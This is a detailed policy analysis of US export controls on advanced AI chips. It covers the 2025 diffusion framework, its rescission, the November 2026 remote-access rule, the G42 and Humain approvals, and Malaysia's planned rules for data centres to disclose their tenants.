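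Exporters could send some less powerful chips to China and other Tier 3 countries after notifying BIS at least 25 days in advance. BIS now also asked them to state whether the chips would go into a computing cluster and whether outside parties would use that cluster, "such as through cloud services". Exporters did not have to name those users.

Operators with universal status would probably have owned most of the large clusters that American and allied companies built in the middle tier. BIS would have known which buildings held their chips, but not who was using them. It seems to have trusted these operators to enforce the ban on training controlled models, and US or allied authorities could easily have taken legal action against them if they failed. A government that wanted to tell another state about a particular tenant would have had only one ready source, the lists from national operators,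 which could have been six months out of date.

### The drafters' case for tiers

BIS argued that training the most advanced models takes very large clusters of chips, which are easier to control than ideas or code. If large clusters stayed in countries with a low risk of theft or misuse, and the weights stayed in secure buildings, adversaries would find it harder to obtain a powerful model. Customers elsewhere could still use the models over the internet. Officials would also have time to study the dangers of each generation of models before the weights and the largest clusters spread more widely.

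A worldwide licence requirement addressed a weakness in the earlier rules. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), credible public reporting had identified Chinese companies that bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was necessary. Each time BIS added a country to the controls, buyers could move to another. A worldwide requirement would have left no such country and let BIS see where chips went and who received them.

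The drafters accepted that chips also had to go abroad. They thought foreign companies would find beneficial uses that American companies would miss, and that American developers might need large clusters overseas to keep their lead. This explains why the framework offered so many ways to export chips without a licence.

Some of the argument depended on judgements that BIS could not prove. BIS used the number of training operations as a stand-in for a model's abilities and said that better measures might become available. If developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power, a quota on chips would hold back fewer developers.

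### The case against

The rule's public docket lists 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, filed in April and asked for "a significant rethink". The association had a commercial interest, but the text of the rule supports several of its criticisms.

The association mainly argued that quotas would push foreign customers towards other suppliers, even ones with less advanced and less secure technology. It feared that American companies would find it hard to win back a country's business once its data centres were built around another company's chips and software. As evidence that alternatives existed, it cited press reports about Alibaba Cloud's expansion abroad and a new Huawei data centre in Egypt. These reports show that Chinese cloud companies were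 looking for customers in the middle tier, but not that quotas would lead customers to choose them, and the Huawei report appeared eight months before the rule did.

The number of sales at stake depends on how many comparable chips other suppliers could have delivered. The association asked BIS to make a verifiable assessment of this before imposing controls, but the rule contains no such assessment. BIS quantified only the paperwork, which it expected to grow by 800 submissions.

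The association also objected that every middle-tier country had the same quota. India and Luxembourg could each have bought about 50,000 H100s, or roughly 35 chips per million people in India and 75,000 per million in Luxembourg. A uniform quota is hard to defend as a way of sharing the benefits of AI, but it makes more sense as a security measure, because a cluster of a given size can train the same model in either country.

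The framework put 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland and Czechia, in the middle tier, not more than twenty as another complaint claimed. The complaint still has force because, as the association pointed out, BIS could have used its existing Country Groups, two of which already identify low-risk partners.

On competition between cloud companies, the association warned that a single large provider could use up a country's whole quota. That risk was limited because the largest American providers would probably have obtained universal status and so not drawn on the quota. The association's warning that universal status would concentrate the market in a few large companies was more persuasive, and the 7 percent limit supports it. A company with 10,000 H100s in total could have put only 700 in any one middle-tier country, fewer than a buyer could import in a year under the low-volume exception.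 Only companies with more than about 24,000 H100s would have gained more from the 7 percent allowance than from the exception.

National status was open to smaller companies, but the cost of FedRAMP High security is a heavier burden for an operator with a few thousand chips than for one with a few hundred thousand. The smaller company would also have had to name its customers to BIS, while a larger competitor with universal status would not. A customer in Kuala Lumpur that wanted to keep its name from the US government would therefore have had a reason to choose a large American cloud over a local one.

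The association predicted that companies would apply for licences early and for more chips than they needed, partly to shut out competitors. The purchase-order requirement would have discouraged purely speculative applications. But an order could be conditional on approval, so a large buyer could still have tied up much of a country's quota at little cost.

It also argued that the limits would soon be out of date, because some members' chips had become nearly four times faster in two years. The national quota and the low-volume limit were both fixed in TPP through 2027, while the ceiling for a company with national status rose eightfold. Faster chips would have used up a fixed quota with fewer units. A country relying on ordinary licences would have fallen further behind the frontier each year, and its data centres would have had more reason to look at suppliers outside US control. An operator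 that switched would no longer have needed a status from BIS or had to file a customer list.

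## The withdrawal of the framework and the response of other governments

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the diffusion framework, two days before companies had to comply with it. The announcement ended the framework in practice, but the regulation remained law until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it and issued a different rule. Foreign governments had objected to the framework mainly because it limited their access to chips. Malaysia, which would have faced a quota under the framework, has since begun to write its own disclosure rules.

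### The reasons BIS gave

BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule "would have stifled American innovation and saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements" and would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, called the Biden policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told enforcement staff not to apply the framework. Another BIS statement, quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, described the framework as "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule".

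The complaint about complexity was fair. Even a sale of a few thousand chips to a company in Warsaw would have meant working through the headquarters test, the exceptions and Poland's quota. The complaint about paperwork is harder to reconcile with BIS's estimate in January that the framework would add only 800 submissions. BIS presumably had in mind larger costs, such as lost sales and the expense of meeting the security standards for approved operators.

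None of these reasons specifically concerned whether BIS needed to know who was renting chips abroad. On the same day, BIS issued guidance on the use of US chips to train Chinese AI models. Kessler also promised to share technology with "trusted foreign countries". The administration still meant to treat countries according to how much it trusted them, but it no longer had a published list.

### What other governments objected to

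The European Commission objected on the day BIS released the framework. Two of its members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about limits on chip exports to selected EU member states and their companies. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk, and said they had already raised their concerns with the outgoing administration.

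The framework had put only ten of the EU's 27 members in the top tier. Under the headquarters test, equipping a large data centre in Frankfurt would have been harder for a Polish firm than for a German competitor. This conflicted with the EU's single market, in which companies from any member state are supposed to compete on equal terms.

China, which was in the bottom tier, objected to the export controls themselves. Its Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in other countries' normal trade with China. A higher quota for Poland or India would not have resolved this objection.

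In May 2025, AFP's *US reverses Biden-era export controls on advanced AI chips* (2025) presented the framework's rescission as a response to countries that said Washington was shutting them out of technology they needed for AI. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also says that US partners and allies protested the framework's impact.

Governments objected to their rank and the chip limits that came with it. Consultation seems to have been a lesser issue, at least for the Commission, which had been able to raise its concerns beforehand. Neither the Commission's statement nor these accounts include any objection to reporting customers to BIS.

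Other governments' silence on the reporting duty is weak evidence that they would accept such reporting. The European Commission responded within hours to a long and technical rule, and no government saw the duty to file customer lists in operation. The duty also depended on a country's tier. A French company could have avoided it through universal status, which was closed to Polish companies. A government that won a place in the top tier would have given its companies a way to avoid the reporting without having to raise the issue.

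After the withdrawal, suppliers could ship AI chips to Poland, Switzerland, India and Malaysia without a licence, as they had before January. The Gulf states gained less, since chips for them had already needed a licence before the framework.

### Eighteen months on the books

A US agency normally repeals a regulation by issuing another one. In May 2025 BIS said only that it planned to do this, and it published two versions of its announcement. In the PDF, dated 12 May, the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission, while on the web page of 13 May it had "announced" one. BIS had put out an updated release by 16 May, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

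BIS did not take the formal step of sending a final rule, "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House budget office for review until 26 February 2026, and the office announced on 13 March that BIS had withdrawn the rule. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes the government's agenda entry for the rule, in which BIS said it intended to rescind "portions" of the framework and replace it with something more streamlined.

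By then Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a fast procedure to strike the rule down. Commerce had not treated the announcement, a press release, as a rule under the act.

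GAO's general counsel answered on 12 May 2026, a year after the announcement. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) treats the planned rescission separately from the order not to enforce. Commerce had not yet taken any of the steps needed to repeal the framework, so the rescission was only a plan and the framework "remains legally in effect". The order not to enforce was already final. It applied to every company under the export rules, governed their future conduct and set aside duties they would otherwise have had. GAO therefore concluded that the order was a rule and that Commerce should have sent it to Congress.

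Commerce had replied that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO has accepted that argument in other cases. When the Department of Education paused penalties for twelve months for student borrowers who missed payments, GAO found that borrowers' obligations had not changed, since they still owed the money and interest kept accruing. Commerce's policy went further because it suspended the framework's licensing and reporting requirements for everyone, with no date for resuming them. GAO also pointed to Commerce's claim that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which would be unlikely if the policy had changed nothing for companies.

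GAO cannot compel an agency to act on such a decision, and BIS continued to ignore the framework. A company that shipped 5,000 H100s to a Polish buyer in late 2025 without a licence was following BIS's announced policy but apparently breaking a regulation that was still in force. The government was unlikely to punish anyone for following that policy. But the law firm Pillsbury noted that the government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute, and advised companies to assess their exposure. Pillsbury also mentioned General Prohibition 10, which bars dealing in an item when one knows that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. Because of that prohibition, doubt about the legality of a sale can also affect later owners of the chips.

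The provisions on tenants also stayed in the regulations, both the customer lists for national status and the warning to cloud providers about controlled models. A provider that ignored the warning ran little risk as long as BIS had told its staff not to enforce it.

### The formal rescission

BIS released the replacement on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), an interim final rule, formally rescinded the framework, which had been law for 22 months. BIS added in the rule that it had never enforced the framework.

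Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what BIS removed:

- the worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips;
- the control on the weights of the most powerful AI models;
- the exception for allied countries and the exception for small purchases;
- the Data Center Validated End User status.

The last item also ended the status that BIS had created in October 2024, before the framework existed. This removed what appears to have been the only published US regulation that required foreign data-centre operators to send BIS a list of customers at fixed intervals. BIS kept a few parts of the framework. According to Morrison Foerster, these include an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the rule that applies US law to chips made abroad with US technology.

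The new rule's licence requirement depends partly on who a data centre's customers are. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence if they wanted to keep them.

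The new threshold is far below any the framework set for tenants. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the framework let a buyer import more than twice as much computing power a year without a licence. The framework also restricted rentals only when they were for training models above 10^26 operations, whereas the new threshold depends on the amount of computing power and applies to almost any use.

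BIS also went back to sorting countries by name. It restored the older licence requirements for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and it now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries it said "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A recipient whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States is exempt if its supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The United Arab Emirates has a separate requirement, with an exception for transactions that involve only approved companies.

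The complaint about second-tier status has therefore been resolved for some countries but not for others. None of the five named countries is in Europe, so the Commission got most of what it had asked for in January 2025. Malaysia and Singapore no longer face a fixed quota, but they are worse off than before the framework, when their buyers needed no licence. The United States now gives a reason for ranking them lower, which is that chips shipped to them may end up with prohibited users. A data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur must also compete with nearby American companies that can import the same chips without a licence.

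BIS also warned governments that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and listed possible consequences, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. It did not define the phrase. To show that it has not tolerated evasion, a government will need to know at least which data centres on its territory rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

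### Malaysia's control on moving chips

On 14 July 2025, two months after BIS announced the rescission, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry said that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin, or moving them through Malaysia to another country, would need a permit. The United States had been pressing Malaysia to stop such chips from reaching China.

The legal basis was the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's export control law. High-performance AI chips were not on the act's list of controlled goods, so the ministry relied on a catch-all provision for unlisted goods. Under this provision, a company that knows or has reason to suspect that someone will misuse an item must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving it. The test resembles the "knowledge" standard in US export law, but the Malaysian rule adds a fixed period in which officials can investigate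 before the goods leave.

The requirement does not cover customers who rent chips remotely. The Singaporean firm with a data centre in Malaysia would need a Malaysian permit to ship its servers to its customer in Shanghai, but it could rent them to that customer over the network without notifying the ministry, because no chip would leave Malaysia. The requirement also does not apply when chips first arrive for use in Malaysia, so it does not give the ministry a register of the chips in the country. It addresses smuggling but leaves rental outside export controls, as BIS's 2009 opinion did in the United States.

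### From chips to customers

On 12 November 2026, three days before BIS released its new rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would require data centres by law to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), drawing on Malaysian and international news agencies, reports that he wanted to know which operators and large cloud companies were behind each site. At the time, 55 of 117 approved data-centre projects were running.

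Johari's stated concern was again the movement of chips. He said some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. He added that if the US authorities needed confirmation, "they can always check with the government for us to confirm". This is a narrow, informal offer to exchange information between states. Malaysia would answer when the United States asked, so US officials would need to suspect something first. Johari was also talking about chips rather than tenants.

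The case in the news at the time involved a data centre tenant, Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, describes a New York Times report that Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba in a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. Megaspeed said it took its US export control obligations "extremely seriously". On 12 November, Johari said the government had no plans to investigate. By 24 November, he said verification was under way with the relevant agencies, and he referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister.

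Malaysia did not publicly contest the US rule's application to rentals on its soil. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, the government said the country's data centres had to comply. Johari told operators that the rule was in force even though his ministry was still asking Washington to clarify it.

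In a written reply to The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, Johari said his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers based in China. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the ministry would collect customer information "on an ongoing basis" under the planned disclosure rules. The minister did not say whether operators would have to name every tenant or only those above a certain size, or how often they would report.

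He did specify that the planned duty will apply only to chips under US export controls. A Malaysian data centre that used only Huawei chips would have nothing to declare, however large its Chinese customers were. If the US lifted its controls on a chip, the Malaysian duty would presumably stop applying to it too.

Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, thought the ministry's lack of data was understandable because operators had never had to disclose their customers and confidentiality agreements bound most of them. He also pointed to colocation, in which an operator provides a building, power and cooling to companies that bring their own servers. Such an operator may have little idea who ultimately uses those servers. He proposed a secure and confidential channel through which the authorities could identify the affected facilities without exposing commercially sensitive information.

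A statute would help with confidentiality agreements, since a company can usually disclose what the law requires. It would help less with colocation unless it also applied to the companies that own the servers. Malaysia does not have such a statute yet. Its Digital Ministry is drafting a data centre bill that it expects to bring to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

The US deadline comes sooner. A Malaysian data centre that already supplies more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies has until about mid-February 2027 to obtain a BIS licence if it wants to keep them as customers. Applicants will have to explain their arrangements to officials in Washington, who may therefore learn the names of Malaysia's largest Chinese tenants before the Malaysian government has a law that entitles it to ask for them.

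## After the framework: guidance, licences and conditions on remote users

From May 2025 until November 2026, when it issued another general rule that covered rentals, BIS enforced no general rule on renting AI chips to foreigners. On the day it announced the end of the diffusion framework, it issued a policy statement and a guide for chip sellers, which explained when existing export law restricted training AI models for Chinese companies. Later in that period, it set conditions on remote users in a rule on chip sales to China and approved large sales to two Gulf companies on terms that do not appear to be public.

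### The policy statement of May 2025

In its two-page statement of 13 May, BIS (2025) described itself as updating its earlier advisory opinions. It did not withdraw the 2009 opinion that renting out computing capacity is not an export. Instead it listed three activities connected with a rental for which a company might need a licence:

- **Supplying the chips.** A company ships advanced chips to a cloud provider or anyone else, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for a party with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau.
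- **Changing the use of chips already delivered.** A cloud provider that already has the chips transfers them for such training. In export law, a "transfer (in-country)" includes a change of end use or end user, so a chip can be transferred without leaving the building.
- **Support by a US person.** An American person or company performs any contract, service or employment, knowing that the work may assist such training.

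In all three cases a licence was necessary only if the company also knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. "Knowledge" had its usual meaning in export law, which includes being aware that something is highly probable.

If the Shanghai company from the earlier example trained a model in Malaysia to recommend clothes to shoppers, nobody needed a licence under the statement, even if everyone involved knew who the tenant was. If the model was for a military intelligence unit, a seller that knew this when it sold the servers needed a licence, and so did an American engineer who knowingly kept the cluster running as an employee of the Singaporean operator.

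The provision on US persons was the most likely to affect an American cloud company, which can rent out chips in Virginia without shipping anything. It rests on section 744.6 of the EAR, which BIS had applied to cloud services in 2009. BIS did not limit the provision to chips under US jurisdiction, so it could have covered an American engineer working on a cluster of Huawei chips.

It was less clear how the change-of-use provision applied to tenants. BIS wrote of training by "the transferee", which suggests someone who receives the chips, whereas a tenant only uses them remotely. BIS could have answered that a provider changes the end use of its own chips when it takes on a tenant that does such training, and it openly adopted that position in November 2026.

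The statement also covered only training. A Chinese military customer that rented chips to run an already trained model was outside all three provisions, although other export rules might have applied.

### Entity Listing without a violation

BIS also warned foreign companies that it could add them to the Entity List "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company items under US jurisdiction, and BIS refuses many licence applications. The interagency committee that decides on Validated End User status also decides on listings, adding companies by majority vote but removing them only by unanimous vote.

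A company can be listed if it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. BIS's example was training models that "could support" weapons or military-intelligence work for a party from a D:5 country. That standard is much easier to meet than the knowledge test. An operator could check its tenant, conclude correctly that it needed no licence, and still be listed and lose its supply of American chips.

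A listing would cost a large operator far more than any one tenant is worth, so the threat gave operators a reason to find out more about their customers than the law required, but no reason to share what they found. Reporting a doubtful tenant to BIS might have drawn attention to the operator, while quietly ending the contract would not have.

### What chip sellers should ask

The companion guide, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists eleven warning signs and seven steps for checking customers. Most of the warning signs concern smuggling, such as a buyer with only a residential address or a freight forwarder that orders large numbers of servers. Others concern who will use the chips, such as a customer whose ultimate parent's headquarters the seller cannot establish, or a cloud provider that cannot affirm that its users are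 not headquartered in China.

BIS advised sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated, who owned it and whether the order suited its business, and to look more closely at companies founded after October 2022, when the chip controls began. It also advised them to get a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers, and ideally to visit the site or send an independent auditor. BIS directed these checks especially at companies outside Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of close US partners.

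BIS asked sellers to give extra scrutiny to data centres able to run 10 megawatts or more of advanced servers. If an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, 10 megawatts is enough for about 7,700 of them. At 40 percent of theoretical speed, those chips would need just over a year to perform 10^26 operations, the diffusion framework's threshold for a controlled model. The request therefore covered sites well below the size needed for the largest training runs. The 10-megawatt figure is useful because a seller can check a building's power supply without learning anything about its tenants.

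The two documents applied different tests to tenants:

| Test | Tenants it covered | Work it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign for cloud providers | Headquarters in China | Any |
| Statement that sellers should request from cloud providers | Headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau | Training any AI model |
| Licence requirement | Headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau | Training a model known to serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence |

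A seller that followed the advice would ask a cloud provider to attest that it did no training for Chinese companies, although most such training needed no licence. BIS presented its lists as suggestions, but a seller that ignored them would have found it harder to argue later that it had not known about a military tenant. Cautious sellers therefore had good reason to treat the suggestions as requirements.

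### Why the checks produced no regular reports

Suppose a server maker is about to sell 10,000 H100s to the Singaporean operator in Malaysia. It knows that the buyer rents out computing power, so it asks whether Chinese companies will train models there. If the operator attests that none will, the maker ships the servers and files the statement. If the operator discloses a Shanghai tenant with military clients, the maker applies for a licence or drops the sale. If the operator refuses to answer, the maker must keep asking or drop the sale, because companies may not "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement.

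BIS learns about the tenant only if the maker applies for a licence. Otherwise the tenant's name stays in company files, if any company has it. Export rules require companies to keep records for five years, and BIS can ask to see them, but an official must first suspect a particular sale.

The checks also take place when chips are sold, which may be a year before the tenant arrives. BIS suggested that buyers promise to follow the export rules and require their own customers to do the same. Through a chain of these promises, the Singaporean operator would be responsible for checking later tenants. It would not have to tell the server maker, BIS or the Malaysian government about them.

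This approach has advantages over the 2024 cloud proposal. It creates no government file of ordinary customers, and the companies doing the checking already deal with the buyers. But it protects other providers less, because a company that turns away a suspicious tenant has no duty to report the tenant, who can then try another data centre with a more convincing story. A government that relied on these checks would also have to investigate each case itself before it could notify another state of a tenant.

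### Remote users of chips sold to China

On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export certain AI chips to China and Macau. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and meet a limit on memory speed. Nvidia's H200, which computes about as fast as an H100 but has better memory, is within both limits.

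To get this treatment, the exporter had to show that the sales would not delay American orders. Total sales of the chip to China and Macau also had to stay within half of what the exporter had shipped to US customers, measured in TPP. Several further conditions concerned people who would use the chips over a network. The exporter had to provide or confirm:

- a list of the intended remote users of any IaaS on the chips who were located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or had their headquarters or ultimate parent there;
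- a description of how the Chinese buyer would check its customers;
- that no military, military-intelligence, weapons or Entity List user would get remote access;
- that a buyer renting out the chips would not pass model weights trained on them to users missing from the licence, unless BIS agreed;
- that it would also keep prohibited users from reaching any algorithm trained on the chips remotely.

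A Shanghai cloud company's customers are mostly Chinese, so the list could include nearly all of them. It has no minimum size. It also covers remote "end users", whereas the 2024 Validated End User scheme called for a data centre's "customers". An operator could satisfy the older wording by naming a reseller, but under the China rule the exporter has to get the end users' names from whichever party to the sale knows them. Tenants from unlisted countries can go unnamed, so a Saudi company renting in Shanghai would not appear.

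The conditions on model weights could be even more demanding, because they apply to models of any size. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the rule would stop a tenant from publishing a model trained on these chips, because BIS could not have a list of everyone who might download it. BIS did not discuss this case, and whether it meant to restrict publication is uncertain.

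The exporter files the list with its application or commits to supplying it before the chips ship. The rule doesn't require updates when tenants change. But the duty to report material changes, which also applied to Validated End User applications, might cover a large new tenant. The exporter would have to make that report, but it may not learn of the tenant unless its contract requires the Chinese buyer to tell it.

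BIS said it would routinely check the certifications' accuracy by any method it thought appropriate. It did not explain how it would check a list of users in Shanghai, where it depends on Chinese cooperation. China's Data Security Law of 2021 might also hinder such checks, as it restricts handing data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. BIS expected the rule to bring 100 more applications a year and 28.3 hours of extra paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That is hardly enough time to prepare a complete list of a large cloud company's users.

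The policy applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Officials still applied a presumption of denial to sales of the same chips to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. Yet the Shanghai company could rent H200s from the Singaporean operator in Malaysia without anyone sending its name to BIS, provided the work was not for weapons or military intelligence. So in early 2026 the published rules gave Washington more information about remote users of new American chips located in Shanghai than about Chinese users of chips located in Malaysia.

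### The approvals for G42 and Humain

In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each GB300 has at least twice the TPP of an H100, so this was equivalent to at least 70,000 H100s per company. The diffusion framework would have limited a whole middle-tier country to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years, not counting purchases by companies with approved status.

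The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not explain. According to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025), BIS was "engaging" with both companies about the requirements and would monitor compliance. This may mean the details were still under discussion when the department announced the approvals, or only that officials were helping the companies prepare.

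Reporting requirements could cover the number and location of chips, security incidents, or customers. The Validated End User guidelines gave officials a model for all of these, and required operators with national status to provide customer lists every six months. Officials may have copied those requirements, but no public document confirms that either company must name any of its tenants.

The approvals were part of wider agreements between governments, and the Commerce Department linked them to US partnerships on AI with both countries. The UAE's ambassador in Washington credited "sustained engagement between both governments" and mentioned Emirati investment in American data centres and energy (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). In return for chips, the UAE could offer investment that most countries could not match.

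Access changed again around the middle of 2026, when Washington eased its export controls for the UAE, according to Varghese's Gulf News report, *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*. Holland & Knight notes that chip sales to the UAE have needed a licence since November unless only approved companies are involved, so a sale involving an unapproved buyer or operator would face closer review. It is less clear whether a tenant counts as involved in the sale of chips that it will later rent.

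### What bilateral terms secure, and what secrecy hides

Officials can tailor a licence to a particular operator by setting conditions on a named site, changing them for the next shipment and holding back chips if a report is missing. G42 and Humain want chips for years to come, so the United States has leverage over them even without a court that can enforce the conditions in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. A general rule such as the 2024 cloud proposal would not give it comparable leverage over a foreign operator that bought nothing from an American cloud company.

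Individual approvals also produced more results than the published scheme. BIS appears never to have publicly granted a data centre Validated End User status, but it approved chips for the two Gulf companies about six months after announcing the end of the framework. Operators may also disclose more in private negotiations, because rivals cannot see what they conceded.

The leverage weakens once the chips have arrived, and it can serve other purposes. A government that wants investment or diplomatic support may overlook a late report. With a published rule, a legislator or competitor can at least check officials' conduct against the text. Outsiders cannot do this for G42 and Humain, because US law keeps licence applications and decisions confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest. Congressional committees, however, can ask to see them.

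The secrecy keeps other governments from learning much from the two approvals. If a Kenyan bank rents chips from G42, neither the bank nor the Kenyan government can tell whether Washington receives the bank's name. Another state that wanted the same information from an Emirati operator would not know what the UAE had already accepted, so it could not ask for equal terms.

The approvals show that two large operators, both strongly backed by their governments, accepted some reporting to a foreign government in exchange for chips. It is unknown whether they would have accepted reports on tenants, or let the United States pass such reports on to others.

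### The November 2026 rule and its presumption of knowledge

By 2026 Chinese companies had rented AI chips in Southeast Asia on a large scale. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a law blog post, points out that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become leading importers of advanced AI chips while Chinese companies could not buy them. It adds that some of the chips were probably smuggled onward, but that renting was attractive because it appeared to be legal.

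The licence requirement that BIS introduced in November 2026 applies once a data centre abroad rents out more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. Those chips would use about 1 megawatt, a tenth of the threshold for extra scrutiny in the 2025 guide. They would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit applies to work far smaller than a frontier training run. BIS also counts all such customers together, so ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would exceed the limit.

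The 2025 policy statement applied only when a company knew about weapons or military-intelligence work. The tenant's headquarters and the amount of computing power are usually enough for the new rule to apply. BIS said officials would consider licence applications case by case.

The rule also changes what happens when an exporter cannot find out who the tenants are. According to Holland & Knight, exporters must obtain information on the data centre's customer checks, including whether persons from a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly own or control any customers. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter has the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), another law-firm summary, calls the missing information a warning sign that the exporter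 must resolve before proceeding. On either reading, an operator that does not disclose its tenants will struggle to buy chips without a licence.

Exporters have to look beyond direct tenants to the tenants' own clients, because the preamble also covers customers from outside China that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. If a Singaporean software firm rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to build a model for a client in Shanghai, the chips count towards the limit. Operators also cannot stay under the limit by dividing Chinese tenants between data centres that work as one pool, because BIS counts those sites together.

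The owner or operator needs a licence if it later starts providing more than 12 million TPP to such companies, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Exporters that ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement. As under the 2025 guidance, private companies do much of the checking, and data centres give most tenants' names to the chip seller rather than to BIS or the host government.

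The rule requires a report about some Chinese customers. It exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS online. BIS will therefore receive reports on customers it considers harmless, such as Chinese shopping sites, but may receive none on a tenant training a language model on 500 H100s. For larger tenants, BIS relies on licence applications.

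### Earlier rentals and the risk of enforcement

BIS also reinterpreted its older rules. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips abroad "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In the November preamble, BIS said that the requirement had always covered shipments to a data centre in which such an entity was the only remote user or used more than half of the computing power. It told exporters that had shipped without the required licence to disclose this voluntarily.

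BIS's new reading is hard to reconcile with the policy statement of May 2025. An operator in Malaysia that rented 80 percent of its chips to a Chinese shopping company could have concluded from that statement that its supplier needed no licence, because the work had nothing to do with weapons or military intelligence. Under the new reading, the supplier had needed one since 2023 if it knew who the chips were for. BIS could reply that the statement concerned other parts of the regulations and didn't claim to list every requirement. Still, a company deciding whether to rent to Chinese tenants would reasonably have relied on it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

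Shortly before the rule came out, Nvidia began to protect itself by telling data-centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator that met this condition would comply with the 2023 rule as BIS read it, but could still exceed the new limit. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to Chinese companies under Nvidia's condition, more than 60 times what the November rule allows without a licence.

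The request for voluntary disclosure could give BIS more names of past tenants than any of its rules had. An exporter that reports itself will usually have to say which data centre it supplied and who was renting there. Companies that disclose can expect lower penalties, but they also give BIS evidence against their customers. Companies confident in their reading of the 2023 rule may prefer to wait.

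The Entity List remains available too. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says the US government reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on such a list. Megaspeed is the cloud company whose Malaysian subsidiary reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba. BIS could list Megaspeed without first proving that it had broken an export rule.

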